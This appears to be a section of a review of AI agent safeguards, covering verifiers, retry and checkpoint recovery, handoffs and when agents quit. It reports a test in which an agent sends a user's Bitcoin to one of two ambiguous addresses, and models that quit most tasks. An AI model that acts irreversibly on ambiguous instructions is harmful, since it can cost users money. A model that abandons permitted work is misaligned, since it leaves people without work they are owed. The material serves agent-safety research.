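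Such cases were rare. The verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of the proposals that broke the rules, but agents completed at most about 5 per cent of tasks without a violation in any setting. After an intervention, they completed 6 to 26 per cent of tasks, with or without a violation. The agents' limited ability may explain these low rates more than blocking does, since they completed only 21 per cent of tasks when nothing went wrong, and 19 per cent when the verifier blocked them but no tool returned an error. The two designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

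Repeated attempts rarely helped. In 28 episodes, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those episodes succeeded. After the third rejection, the software let the last proposal through so that the episode could continue. Letting a rejected proposal through is acceptable in an experiment, but a real system should ask a person or stop after the second identical rejection.

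### Undoing a step whose result is unknown

To undo or repeat a step, an agent has to know what the step did. Suppose it charges a customer 1,200 dollars and the connection fails before the payment service confirms. If the charge went through, trying again charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such faults. Each run with a fault has a matching run without one, which separates an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task.

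The main study used two small Llama models in 5,760 runs of 12 business workflows. Without a fault, agents completed 84 per cent of the workflows. When a confirmation was missing, they recovered in 47 per cent of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53 per cent of trials. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed about 80 per cent of the workflows when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only about 21 per cent of cases when the software just retried.

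Recovery depended on when the connection failed. The table gives the newer models' recovery rates on four workflows that allowed all three kinds of fault:

| When the fault occurred | Retry immediately | Check the result, then retry if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| During the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

All the recoveries in the middle row came from one cloud workflow, where the agent could see which part of the change had already happened. These faults were technical, but a guard that stops a tool call halfway could also leave an agent with a partly finished change, so it is safer for the guard to check a call before it starts.

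The most effective remedy was to have the services support *idempotency keys*, labels attached to requests that let a service detect a repeat and ignore it. When all 12 workflows supported these keys, the newer models recovered in 97 per cent of cases and duplicated nothing. A designer who controls the tools can therefore make retries much safer without a better model.

### Choosing which checkpoint to restore

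Restoring a checkpoint can reverse many steps at once, but only within the system that saved it. UndoBench left this method out of its main comparison partly because an agent can't snapshot a remote payment service.

The latest checkpoint may also be the wrong one to restore. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then an edited version that fails a check. If a later tool call fails, restoring the newest version brings back the bad edit. They define *recoverability* as a system's ability either to choose a saved state that current evidence supports, along with a permitted next action, or to refuse to continue automatically.

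A rule that restored the newest checkpoint chose the rejected version in all 24 tests, four of them scripted and 20 using documents written by a language model. Later repairs still led to a correct result every time, so a check of only the final document would have missed the bad choice. A rule that required an approved checkpoint chose correctly in all 24 tests. These results follow directly from how the researchers built the cases, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

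Checkpoints also reduced the work needed to recover from a failure. When an action failed after one, three or seven successful steps, starting again took two, four or eight extra actions, while restoring a checkpoint took one.

Even a good checkpoint doesn't always make it safe to continue. In another test, the system had to continue when the evidence for a checkpoint was current, and stop when that evidence had expired or an outside action might already have taken effect. It decided correctly in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24. The researchers supplied the rules and the facts, so the test shows that software can enforce such decisions, but it doesn't show that an agent can judge the evidence itself.

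### Handing over and quitting

A person who takes over needs to know where the work stands. Zhang and Liu propose a handoff package with the chosen recovery point, the relevant files, the intended next action and any open questions, but they have not tested it. For the migration, the engineer would need the package to show whether the old addresses still exist.

An agent can quit without anyone's help, but agents seldom do so unless told to. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and serious risks. In one task, a user asked an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With ordinary instructions, the agent sent it to the first. When the prompt mentioned that it could quit, the agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway.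 When the prompt required it to quit if it lacked the information to act safely, it stopped and asked which address was right.

On a scale from 0 to 3, the strict instruction raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely offering the option raised safety by 0.17. The effect of the strict instruction varied widely between models:

| Model | Safety: before, after | Helpfulness: before, after | Tasks quit |
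|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0% |

The agent that quit 72 per cent of its tasks lost little helpfulness, because the simulator was set up to make tasks go wrong and the agents were not very helpful to begin with. Quitting that often would normally make an agent useless. The experiment included no ordinary tasks, so it can't show how often the instruction would make an agent abandon safe work. The instruction is meant to limit this by telling the agent not to quit if another action is definitely safe, or if it can safely find out more first.

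An agent that quits may abandon a task it would have completed correctly, and results from a coding monitor give some idea of how often. The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (2026) saved 34 per cent of tokens and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 13.6 per cent. If that rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor flagged and stopped, it lost about one correct solution in seven.

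Quitting partway can also leave a system worse off than finishing or never starting. If the agent stops after copying the addresses, the shop just has a spare table, but if it stops after deleting the old table and before pointing the website to the new one, customers can't place orders. The designer can avoid this by having the agent switch the website over first, check that orders work, and delete the old table last. The agent can then quit just before the deletion, which is the most dangerous step, without breaking anything.
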